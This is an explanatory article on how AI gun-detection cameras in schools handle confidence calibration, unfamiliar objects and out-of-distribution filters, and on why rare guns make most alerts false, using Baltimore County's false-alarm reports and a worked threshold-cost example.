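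Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number called the temperature, does not fix extreme confidence about an unfamiliar object. If the score for "gun" leads the alternative by 10, a temperature of 2 cuts the lead to 5, but the network still gives "gun" a probability of 0.993. Hein and colleagues point out that a lead that grows without limit will still do so after division by any fixed temperature.

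### Why calibration may not survive a move

Guo and colleagues assumed that the pictures used for calibration come from the same distribution as those the network will process later. Pictures from a new school break this assumption. Suppose 100 detections in the developer's calibration pictures score about 0.9, and 90 of them are guns and 10 are phones. At the school, glare makes phones look more like pistols, so 40 phones reach that score for every 90 guns. Only 90 out of 130 detections with that score are now guns, or 69 per cent. Guns are also rarer in any school than in the developer's pictures, which would make the share far lower still.

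According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a detector may be overconfident or underconfident on new footage, and the error can differ between classes, object sizes and parts of the picture. Calibrating the detector with a single temperature cannot correct both scores that are too high for distant phones and scores that are too low for nearby guns.

*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) found that recalibration for regions of one size can fail for other sizes, even at the same site. The paper recalibrated two detectors' estimates of whether a region of the picture was empty. For regions of one size, a two-parameter method related to temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For regions of other sizes, the error was roughly as high as before recalibration. The paper tested estimates of empty space, not label scores, but a person walking towards a camera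 also takes up more of the picture, so a vendor should check a gun detector's calibration at several distances.

Recalibration may also improve the confidence scores without improving the detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration brought the scores closer to the detector's actual accuracy, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another test, a detector's threshold was tuned on one set of driving pictures and left unchanged for a different set, where most of the detector's errors were misses. Neither method could guarantee a miss rate under the new conditions.

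Recalibrating the model on the school's own cameras could correct the scores, but it requires labelled pictures. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes estimating the model's accuracy on unlabelled pictures from the new site and adjusting the scores to match. The result can only be as good as that estimate. A staged test with replica guns would provide labels, but it cannot show how often a score of 0.9 is right in daily use, because that depends largely on how many of the passes include a gun, which the tester decides. A log of real alerts and their outcomes would be better evidence, and a district with thousands of alerts a year could compile one.

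### How detectors label unknown objects

A classifier has to label every picture it receives, but a detector can either ignore an object of a kind it wasn't trained on or draw a box around it and give it a known label. Ignoring such an object could be disastrous for a self-driving car, but it is the correct result when the object is a clarinet and the system is a school's gun detector.

Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, proposed the first test procedure for this problem, known as open-set object detection. They trained detectors on the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection that includes cows and horses but no elephants, and tested them on objects outside those categories. In example pictures containing elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, the detector Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse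 with 0.93, and another detector, RetinaNet, reported a cow with 0.77. In a similar example from *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022), Faster R-CNN confidently labelled a zebra as a horse. These examples show how high the scores can be, but they don't measure how often such errors happen.

The detectors have different ways of rejecting an object, and each has a weakness:

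- Faster R-CNN uses softmax with an extra "background" label, which it learns from a necessarily incomplete set of examples.
- RetinaNet uses a sigmoid for each label and should score them all low when it meets an unknown object. Nothing in its training ensures this for objects unlike the training examples.
- The early YOLO detectors first compute an "objectness" score, intended as the probability that a region contains one of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that many unknown objects also score high, so it works more like a test for objects in general.

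The background label offers even less protection than it appears to, because detectors of this type can report an object even when "background" scores higher. Dhamija and colleagues explain that "background" often scores higher than the correct label even for known objects. A detector with a threshold of 0.3 could therefore report a gun at 0.35 while giving "background" 0.6. This cannot happen with a threshold above 0.5, because softmax scores add up to 1.

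To measure the damage from unknown objects, researchers use a figure called wilderness impact. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) gives it as

WI = FPᵤ / (TPₖ + FPₖ),

where FPᵤ is the number of false detections caused by unknown objects, and TPₖ and FPₖ are the true and false detections of known classes. Suppose a gun detector makes 80 correct and 20 false detections on pictures that contain only familiar objects, and 25 more false detections when the testers add pictures of unfamiliar ones. The wilderness impact is 25 / 100, or 0.25, and precision falls from 80 to 64 per cent.

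The result depends on how many unfamiliar pictures the testers add, so *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) repeats its test with growing shares of them. A related measure, absolute open-set error, counts the unknown objects that the detector labels as known ones. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) argues that both figures measure how well a detector handles known objects, not whether it can find unknown ones. That is a fair criticism in robotics, but a school mainly needs to know how many extra false alarms to expect.

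More recently, *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed which unknown objects cause the trouble. It tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR on pictures of unknown objects, after removing any that also contained known ones. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, it sorted the pictures into two groups by similarity to the training categories. A zebra or a fox counted as "near", because VOC includes horses and dogs. For detectors trained on driving scenes, the test objects had even less in common with the training categories, so they formed a third group, "farther".

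The detectors were most likely to give a known label to near objects, and they mostly ignored the more distant ones. Montoya and colleagues also added methods meant to mark detections as unknown. These correctly identified about 14 per cent of the near objects, and between 3 and 9 per cent of the farthest, depending on the method.

This pattern is partly reassuring for schools. A gun detector should ignore most of the unfamiliar things that students carry, and false alarms should come mainly from the minority that resemble guns, such as a clarinet held at the shoulder. The pattern also limits how much the ReLU theorem can explain, because the theorem concerns inputs very far from the training data, whereas these detectors were most likely to mislabel objects close to it. The two results are compatible, since "far" refers to pixel values in the theorem and to kinds of object in the experiment.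 But an object's resemblance to a gun is the more likely explanation for a false alert.

Raising the threshold removes some of these errors, but it also discards correct detections. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) compared the ordinary confidence score with a score designed to flag unfamiliar objects, limiting each to at most 100 unknown objects mislabeled as known ones. Within that limit, on one test set, the ordinary score lost 1,720 more correct detections than the specialized score with Faster R-CNN, and 3,797 more with RetinaNet.

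## Methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs, and how well they work

A gun detector's confidence score is a poor guide to whether an object is unfamiliar, so a developer can add a separate familiarity score, which measures how closely a picture resembles the training data. If a suspected gun scores below a cut-off, the system abstains, either raising no alert or marking the picture as unfamiliar for a slower check. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Many of the methods work on already-trained networks, so a vendor could add one to an existing product.

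Any such filter will accept some unfamiliar objects and reject some familiar ones, and the balance depends on the cut-off. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that pass when the cut-off is set so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures pass. If 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar pictures pass at that cut-off, the FPR95 is 30 per cent. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but a false positive here is an unfamiliar picture that the filter accepted, not a false alarm about a gun.

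AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) can be calculated without choosing a cut-off score. It is the chance that a random familiar picture gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. If three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.4, the familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent.

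A method can have a respectable AUROC but a poor FPR95. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 94 corresponds to an FPR95 of about 30 per cent. An AUROC of 76 corresponds to about 74 per cent, which means the method would accept roughly three in four unfamiliar objects as familiar.

### Scores from the network's output

The simplest familiarity score is the highest softmax probability that the network gives to any label, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017:

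*s*(*x*) = maxₖ *p*ₖ.

One method treats an input as unfamiliar when the network's highest class score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is low, on the assumption that a network will be less sure about things it has not seen. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that MSP still competes with much more elaborate methods. But it adds nothing for gun alerts. Softmax scores add up to 1, so a "gun" score above 0.5 is always the highest score, and therefore the MSP. Rejecting alerts with a low MSP then has the same effect as raising the alert threshold.

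The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses information that softmax discards. With *z*ₖ as the raw score for label *k*,

*E*(*x*) = −ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ).

Lower energy means that the picture is more familiar.

| Raw score, "gun" | Raw score, "other" | Maximum softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | −3.1 |
| 8.0 | 5.8 | 0.90 | −8.1 |

Both pictures have the same confidence score because the raw scores differ by 2.2 in each. Their energies differ because energy also depends on the size of the largest raw score, as rearranging the formula shows: *E* = −*z*ₘₐₓ + ln *p*ₘₐₓ. With a cut-off at −5, the system would abstain on the first picture and accept the second.

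Energy helps only if unfamiliar objects produce low raw scores. A clarinet that strongly matches the network's patterns for a rifle gets a low energy, as a real rifle would. If a detector has a single "gun" label with a sigmoid, the confidence score and the energy both depend on the same raw score, so they rank all pictures in the same order. An energy filter would then have the same effect as raising the confidence threshold.

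### Distance from the training pictures

Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers that it computes just before the raw scores. Pictures that the network treats as similar have similar features. The Mahalanobis method, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, works in three steps:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and record their features.
2. Compute the average features μ꜀ for each label *c*, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features spread around those averages and how they vary together.
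3. Take the features *e*(*x*) of a new picture and measure their distance from the nearest average, in units of the usual spread:

*s*(*x*) = −min꜀ (*e*(*x*) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ꜀).

Suppose the network has only two features, which vary independently. The training guns average (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. A picture at (2, 0) has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, while a picture at (0, 2) has (2/0.5)² = 16. If the features follow bell curves, 95 per cent of guns like those in training have a squared distance below 6.0. With that cutoff, the filter would accept the first picture and reject the second, although both are 2 units from the average in ordinary distance.

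The method can go wrong if one label covers two separate clusters. When handguns and rifles share the label "gun", their average may lie in the empty space between them, and the method would rate a strange object there as very familiar. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a nearest-neighbour alternative that assumes nothing about the shape of a cluster and measures the distance to the training pictures themselves. The score usually depends on the distance to the *k*-th closest training picture, so this method would rate a picture in the empty space as unfamiliar. The system must store the features of its training pictures, which takes memory and, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5*, makes privacy attacks possible.

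### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. Developers collect pictures of things outside the known labels and train the network to be undecided about them. The loss, averaged over both sets of pictures, is

*L* = mean over labelled pictures of [−ln *p*ᵧ] + α × mean over outliers of [−(1/*K*) Σₖ ln *p*ₖ].

The first part is the cross-entropy loss, with *p*ᵧ as the score for the correct label. The second part is lowest when the network gives all *K* labels the same score, and α sets its weight. With two labels, the second part before weighting is 1.20 if the network gives an outlier scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if both scores are 0.5.

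Scoring an unfamiliar object at 0.5 makes sense for a network that must sort every picture into cats or dogs. A gun detector usually has a label for everything that isn't a gun, so the right score for a clarinet is close to 0. Adding the clarinet to the training data as a hard negative therefore pushes its score towards 0 rather than 0.5. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) took this approach, using a collection of pictures that software easily mistakes for guns.

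Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) was designed for object detectors and doesn't need pictures of unfamiliar objects. It fits a bell curve to the features of each label, draws artificial points from the thin edges of those curves, and trains the detector to separate these points from real objects by their energy. Whether this helps depends on how closely the features of real unfamiliar objects resemble the artificial points.

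### Comparing the picture with a list of names

A vision-language model can score how well any phrase fits a picture. It converts the picture *x* and the phrase into lists of numbers, *h*(*x*) and *t*, and their similarity *h*(*x*)·*t* is higher when the phrase fits the picture. The MCM method applies softmax to the similarities for the known names and takes the highest value, which makes it a counterpart of MSP.

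NegLabel adds "negative" names for things outside the known labels. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, write its score as

*s*(*x*) = Σ꜀ *a*(*x*, *t*꜀) / [Σ꜀ *a*(*x*, *t*꜀) + Σₘ *a*(*x*, *t*ₘ)], with *a*(*x*, *t*) = exp(*h*(*x*)·*t* / 0.01),

where *c* runs over the known names and *m* over the negative ones. The score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to known names.

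Suppose a picture of a clarinet has a similarity of 0.27 to "rifle", the only known name, and 0.29 to "clarinet", a negative name. The score is 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, and the system abstains. If "clarinet" is not on the list and the closest negative name is "umbrella", at 0.24, the score is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95. Like a training set of look-alike objects, the method can miss objects that nobody thought to include, but a vendor can fix this for a particular object by typing a word instead of collecting thousands of pictures.

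### Results on far and near objects

Researchers report results separately for far and near out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures, where "near" means that the objects resemble those the system was trained to recognise. Near objects matter most in gun detection because a detector already ignores most things that look nothing like a gun.

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on shared test sets. The table gives the AUROC for networks trained to recognise 200 or 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet. The team did not run VOS or outlier exposure on the larger set.

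| Method | 200 kinds, near | 200 kinds, far | 1,000 kinds, near | 1,000 kinds, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.3 | 90.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 90.9 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 61.9 | 74.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.6 | 93.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 | – | – |
| Outlier exposure | 84.8 | 89.0 | – | – |

Energy and nearest neighbour beat maximum softmax on far objects but not on near ones. VOS scored almost the same as plain energy, though the test used whole-image classifiers and its developers designed it for detectors. Outlier exposure gave the best near result in the table. Its advantage was much larger on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, where it scored 88.3 on near objects and maximum softmax scored 80.3. Zhang and colleagues explain that the training outliers there resembled one of the near test sets.

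In near tests, where the unfamiliar objects resemble the known ones, the best score on 1,000 kinds of object was 82.2. It came from training on distorted pictures and then trimming the network's internal signals with a method called ASH. No method was best on every test set, and the ranking changed considerably between small and large collections. *BootOOD* (2025) also reports that methods added after training often stop improving when unfamiliar objects resemble the known ones.

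Part of the gap between near and far objects in the ImageNet results arises because Zhang and colleagues sorted those test sets by how hard the methods found them. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, maximum softmax did slightly better on near objects than on far ones (80.3 against 77.8). But Montoya and colleagues, who also sorted by content, found that detectors gave known labels to near objects more often than to far ones.

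Some older results came from faulty test sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that more than half the pictures in some sets of "unfamiliar" objects showed known ones. Methods lost points for correctly accepting those pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues then released NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-checked pictures. Balachandran found the reverse mistake in a test on scanned documents, where the training data included the supposedly unfamiliar class. After he removed that class and retrained the network, one method's AUROC rose from 33 to 91.

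Object detectors add another difficulty, because the filter can check only the boxes that the detector reports. In the benchmark that accompanied VOS, Montoya and colleagues found that one detector reported nothing in up to 59 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures, so its results came only from the remaining pictures. They consider this a flaw, but it matters less for a school, where the filter is needed only when the detector reports a gun.

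### Pictures that people had mislabelled

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues introduced a much harder test. ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures each carry one of 1,000 labels, but a recent re-examination found no matching label for 2,597 of them. Trained annotators studied each of these pictures using reverse image search and AI-generated descriptions. They found that 655 clearly showed something outside the 1,000 labels, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled "electric ray". Another 962 showed an object that the labels did cover, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

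The next table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the study's eight classifiers, with whichever of 21 methods worked best on each test set.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Number | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| Assorted objects (OpenImage-O) | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

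These figures are optimistic for a school, because it cannot choose the best method for each kind of object before that object appears. The last figure comes from only 655 pictures, so chance could move it by about 4 points either way, but that is far too little to explain the difference from the other sets. The best FPR95 across all eight classifiers was 64.4 per cent, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

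All 655 pictures had already passed a human check under the wrong label, so they are not typical unfamiliar objects. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how a filter would treat everything students carry. But the Florida clarinet got past human analysts in much the same way, so the test is relevant to the false alarms most likely to bring the police.

Vision-language models did better when given good negative names. Without any, the average of their best FPR95 results was 77.8 per cent. Names from WordNet, a general dictionary database, reduced it to 74.6, while a language model's suggestions of close relatives for each known label reduced it to 58.6. With the correct names of the 522 unfamiliar kinds, the average fell to 13.8, and the best model reached 6.0. The models could therefore tell most of the objects apart, but only when given the right names to compare them with.

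A gun detector has only a few known labels, so a list of similar-looking objects might be easier to complete than it would be for a system with 1,000 labels. A language model could suggest clarinets, umbrellas, drills and camera tripods, and a vendor could add an object the same day it causes a false alarm. The list would not help much if the object covers only 13 pixels.

### Familiar guns in unfamiliar conditions

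A detector should report a pistol in grainy night-time security video, but the image may look quite unlike the training data. A familiarity filter could then reject it because of the video quality. The usual tests leave this problem out.

Zhang and colleagues tested filters by adding blurred, restyled and otherwise altered pictures of known objects to the familiar group, all of which a good filter should accept. In the test with 1,000 kinds of object, the near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points, and that of maximum softmax fell from 76.0 to 60.8. The filters were often reacting to the style or quality of a picture rather than to an unknown object. If a vendor tunes a filter on clear photographs and installs it on old cameras, it could therefore reject many real guns as unfamiliar, including those of familiar designs.

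Results also may not carry over from one field to another. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) cites large medical and industrial tests in which many methods performed very differently than in the settings where researchers developed them. Security video is another change of setting, so an ImageNet ranking is weak evidence about which filter a school should use.

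How well these methods work also depends on what the unfamiliar part of an image looks like. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that most did worse when a hard-to-detect oddity looked unlike the region the network relied on. With a classifier of red skin lesions, the Mahalanobis method's AUROC was 31.5 per cent higher for red ink marks than for black ones. If gun detectors behave similarly, a filter might flag a strange dark object in a hand more readily than a brightly coloured one, even if the bright one is more conspicuous to a person.

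### Limits in theory

A method that learns only from familiar pictures has no direct information about what unfamiliar ones look like. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) analyses this problem using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. Under this theory, a problem is learnable if, given enough training data, some method's error gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error with high probability. Fang derives a condition that any learnable version of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection must meet and proves that some versions are not learnable.

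If unfamiliar objects can be anything at all, there must be a limit to how well a filter can detect them. To be useful, a filter must accept new pictures of guns as well as those it was trained on. Some unfamiliar object could produce pictures within that accepted range, and more pictures of guns will not reveal which object it is.

The impossibility results apply only under their stated conditions, and Fang finds that some of these may not hold in practice. A school's cameras, for example, see only a limited range of objects. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard called non-uniform learnability. Roughly, this standard allows the amount of training data needed to vary from case to case, whereas the stricter one requires a single amount to be enough for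 all cases. The impossibility results rule out a filter that always works, but they don't predict how often a particular filter would catch a harmless object such as a clarinet.

### Whether the methods answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make the more practical objection that improving the formulas cannot fully solve the problem, because the methods don't measure whether an object is of a kind missing from the network's training data, which is what a school wants to know. Distance methods measure whether the object's features are unusual, and output-based methods measure whether no known label scores clearly above the others.

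Their evidence against distance methods includes a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis method scored an AUROC of only 54 per cent. Likewise, a gun detector trained without clarinets may not have learned to detect the keys along a clarinet's tube, because it could recognise rifles without them.

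Even when the features contain the right information, a filter may not use the relevant ones. Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar pictures, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But combinations chosen for one set often made results worse on others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of object will appear.

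A network's output can also be uncertain for familiar pictures, such as photographs that show several known objects and so could take more than one label. Output-based scores could barely distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 60 per cent. Similarly, in gun detection, a filter that rejects uncertain pictures would tend to reject a half-hidden pistol, even if the training data contained many such examples.

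Li and colleagues found that the common remedies had limits of their own:

- Adding an "unseen" label worked when the training outliers resembled the test objects. A network that learned this label from cups and skyscrapers applied it to bottles and cans but failed on hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on altered pictures of known objects by more than 10 per cent, which is a serious drawback for a detector that has to work on poor video.
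- Larger models helped, but slowly. For the largest one, even a classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar features fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

The argument has drawn few direct replies. Balachandran calls his work complementary to it, since he studied faulty tests rather than the methods' basic aim. After correcting the faults, he too found that a classifier given examples of the unfamiliar class could recognise it well, while methods without such examples did worse.

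*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, concludes, as Li and colleagues do, that maximum softmax reflects the network's uncertainty and does not suit OOD detection. But it reports that a generative method, which models the familiar data directly, worked very well. Li and colleagues found that generative models of images can fail badly, and that fitting the familiar data better can even make detection worse. The two results come from very different data, so neither shows whether a generative filter would work on security video.

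The objection convincingly explains why these methods fail on near objects. The methods can still be useful, because two different questions can often have the same answer, as they did for the plants that EVA02-L's filter rejected almost 99 per cent of the time. The *Fi-ImageNet-1k* results also suggest that vision-language models already have many of the features that a narrow classifier lacks. For a school, the most important measure is how many false alarms a filter removes for each real gun it causes the system to miss.

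### The cost of abstention in gun detection

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 unfamiliar harmless objects, 1,000 familiar harmless ones, 100 guns of familiar designs and 20 guns of unfamiliar designs. The example includes far more guns than a school would ever encounter, which makes the losses easier to see. The filter accepts 95 per cent of familiar objects, including guns. We pessimistically assume that it treats unfamiliar guns like any other unfamiliar object.

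| Flagged by the detector | No filter | FPR95 of 30% | FPR95 of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar harmless objects | 1,000 | 300 | 650 |
| Familiar harmless objects | 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Guns of familiar designs | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Guns of unfamiliar designs | 20 | 6 | 13 |

With an FPR95 of 30 per cent, the filter removes 700 of the 1,000 unfamiliar false alarms, but only 750 of the 2,000 false alarms overall. It also loses 19 of the 120 guns. With an FPR95 of 65 per cent, close to the best classifier result on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, it removes 400 of the 2,000 false alarms and loses 12 guns. In practice, the filter would probably lose fewer unfamiliar guns, because an unusual pistol still has more in common with the training guns than a clarinet does.

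A school could choose a more cautious cut-off that accepts 99 per cent of familiar guns. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the filter with an FPR95 of 30 per cent would accept about 56 per cent of unfamiliar objects at that cut-off. It would reject 1 of the 100 familiar guns and remove about 440 false alarms from unfamiliar objects, instead of 700.

Before buying a filter, a district should ask the vendor how it compares with raising the alert threshold. The vendor can raise the threshold until the detector misses as many guns as it does with the filter, then count the false alarms in each case. The test should include gun designs absent from the training data and footage from the district's own cameras. A filter that does no better than a higher threshold only adds complexity.

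An attacker could also exploit abstention by covering a pistol in coloured tape, so that the filter rejects it as unfamiliar even though the detector recognised it. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can easily defeat existing OOD methods. Sending unfamiliar pictures to a person instead of discarding them would reduce this danger, but reviewers would lose much of the time the filter saves them.

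A filter for unfamiliar inputs is least useful when the network misidentifies a familiar object. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection did poorly at catching a model's ordinary errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore argues for testing both abilities together. This would suit gun detection, because a false alarm can bring the police whether or not the object was familiar.

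Even a familiarity score that works correctly will miss some false alarms, because some harmless objects have features very close to those of the training guns. In the earlier example with two features, the training guns average (0, 0) and the cut-off is a squared distance of 6.0. A blurred phone in a fist might land at (0.1, 0.1), with a squared distance of 0.04. That is closer to the average than almost every real gun, so a filter strict enough to reject the phone would also reject nearly all the guns. Scores based on nearest neighbours or energy would miss it too, because its nearest neighbours would be guns and its energy would be about as low as theirs.

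## Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

No filter removes every false alarm. Where guns are very rare, any detector, however well trained, will produce more false alerts than true ones, even if its error rate is tiny.

Count each occasion on which a camera sees a person or an object as one sighting. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of sightings that show a gun. *R* is the recall, and *F* is the share of harmless sightings that raise an alert. Among *N* sightings there are *bN* guns, and the detector raises an alert for *RbN* of them. There are also (1 − *b*)*N* harmless sightings, which produce *F*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. Precision is the number of real alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels out:

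precision = *Rb* / [*Rb* + *F*(1 − *b*)].

A detector might have 95 per cent recall and raise one false alarm per 100,000 harmless sightings. If one sighting in a million includes a visible gun, 100 million sightings will include 100 guns, and the detector will report 95 of them. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, will be about 9 per cent (95 / 1,095).

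The same detector does much better where guns are more common.

| Visible guns | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 sightings | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.9% |

An alert is strong evidence in every row, because it multiplies the odds of a gun by *R*/*F*, which is 95,000 here. But if the odds start at one to a million, an alert raises them only to about one to ten. Improving recall would hardly help, but reducing false alarms would. At one gun per million sightings, a detector that found every gun would raise precision from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth of their current rate would raise it to 49 per cent.

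Precision therefore depends as much on how often guns appear in a building as on the software. High precision in a vendor's test where half the pictures show guns is almost no evidence of high precision in a school, where guns are rare. To compare two products, a buyer needs each one's recall and number of false alarms per camera per month, measured on the same cameras.

### Baltimore County's alerts

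Lon Engel, the lawyer for the Kenwood students, told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. He represents one side, and the station gives no source for the number. But 12 a day is about 4,400 a year, which fits the "thousands of alerts" since 2023 in the inspector general's report.

Twelve false alarms a day is one every two hours across the district, but any one camera rarely raises one. With the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, the average is one false alarm per camera every 792 days, or a little over two years. With the district's own figure of 7,000 cameras, it is one about every 19 months. If the software examined two frames a second from each camera, it would process 1.6 billion frames a day and raise one false alarm per 137 million frames.

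The formula uses sightings rather than frames, and nobody has published a count of sightings. If each camera saw 126 people or objects a day, the district would have about 1.2 million sightings a day, and 12 false alarms would be one per 100,000, as in the worked example. But at one gun per million sightings, cameras would see more than 400 guns a year, which is hard to believe for a school district unless most of them are officers' own pistols. The true base rate and the precision are probably much lower.

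The inspector general's figure also suggests that most alerts are false. The Baltimore Banner reported, "Fewer than 1% of the alerts required alerting law enforcement." The New Republic, like the students' lawsuit, treats this as a statement about errors, saying that 99 per cent of alerts had been false positives. The two statements would be the same only if the alerts that required the police were exactly the ones about real guns.

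Neither is certain. An alert about a school police officer's pistol is correct but needs no call, though such alerts may be uncommon. ROC, an American company that sells a gun detector, says it trains its product on brandished weapons, and a detector trained that way might ignore most holstered ones. *Baltimore County school board requests more school safety data* (WYPR, 2024) reports that when a board member asked in August 2024 what the cameras had found, the superintendent offered a report on false alarms and gave water guns as an example. An alert about a water gun is a false alarm, but a different kind of error from one about a bag of chips.

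The 1 per cent may also include false alarms. CBS News' *AI gun detection system triggers false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reported that police went to Parkville High School after an Omnilert warning in November 2025 and found no threat. If the district counts such cases as alerts that required the police, they are part of the 1 per cent. "Nearly all alerts were false" is the most likely reading, but the inspector general's sentence does not establish it. The district could settle the question by sorting its alerts into real guns, officers' guns, replicas and toys, and everything else.

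The students allege that the Kenwood alert had a 90 per cent confidence rating. Very few alerts in Baltimore County needed the police, so ratings that high could reflect the real chance that an alert showed a gun only if hardly any alerts received them, or if most of those that did showed guns that caused no concern.

Guns are much rarer in schools than in the laboratory's pictures, and this difference in base rate is enough to explain the gap. Suppose the developer calibrated the scores on pictures of which half showed guns. A score of 0.9 then means that guns produce this score nine times as often as harmless objects do. If only one sighting in a million is a gun, an object with the same score has about a nine in a million chance of being a gun.

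The program can still be useful despite its false alarms, because people check the alerts. If reviewers spend two minutes on each of 12 alerts a day, checking takes 24 minutes a day. Finding even one gun a year is worth that time, as long as no false alarms get past the reviewers.

### The case for a low threshold and the case against

When a district picks a threshold, it chooses how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one more missed gun. ROC advises against using the same setting everywhere and contrasts a busy downtown corridor with a quiet school perimeter.

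Vendors such as Omnilert argue for a low alert threshold because missing a gun can have severe consequences. ROC cites FBI figures of 223 active-shooter incidents in the United States from 2020 to 2024, most of which ended within a few minutes and about three in four of which ended before the police arrived. If a shooting lasts three minutes, an alert one minute earlier could save lives, which matters more than any amount of time control-room staff waste on false alerts.

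This is right about shootings, but it overstates the harm of the average miss, which is only the harm that an alert would have prevented. The student at Antioch fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark, so an alert at the moment he drew would have left almost no time to act. An alert helps most when somebody carries a gun openly for a while before using it. Some visible guns, such as a pistol that a student shows to friends, never lead to a shooting, though a school would still want to know about them.

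Critics argue that false alarms do the same kind of harm, because they bring armed police to children. Engel said after the Kenwood search that the four students were lucky nobody was shot. Taki Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen is in therapy and avoids the benches where officers stopped him. Jacobs quotes Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, who warns that systems with frequent false alarms expose children to needless lockdowns and policing, and may also create a false sense of security.

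Frequent false alarms can also wear down the people who receive them, a problem called alarm fatigue. ROC lists it among the common ways alert systems fail. In The New Republic's account of the Kenwood search, one officer told the students that "AI is not the best" and another swore about "Omnilerts", as if they had dealt with such alerts before. These remarks hint at alarm fatigue, but two remarks are weak evidence, and the officers had still drawn their guns. If reviewers or police do start to doubt alerts, a lower threshold can leave a school less safe, because people act on fewer guns even though the software reports more.

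### How the best threshold moves

Both sides' costs fit into one sum. If a district's cameras see *G* guns and *H* harmless things in a year, the expected cost of a threshold is

*G* × (1 − *R*) × cost of a miss + *H* × *F* × cost of a false alarm.

The following figures are invented, for a district whose cameras see ten guns a year.

| Threshold | Guns missed | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
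| Low | 1 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 4,000 |
| High | 4 | 500 |

In this example, a false alarm that a reviewer dismisses counts as 1 point of harm, a false alarm that brings armed police as 1,000, and a missed gun as 100,000. The totals, in thousands of points, depend on how many false alarms the reviewers fail to dismiss.

| False alarms that reach the police | Low threshold | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
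| None | **120** | 204 | 401 |
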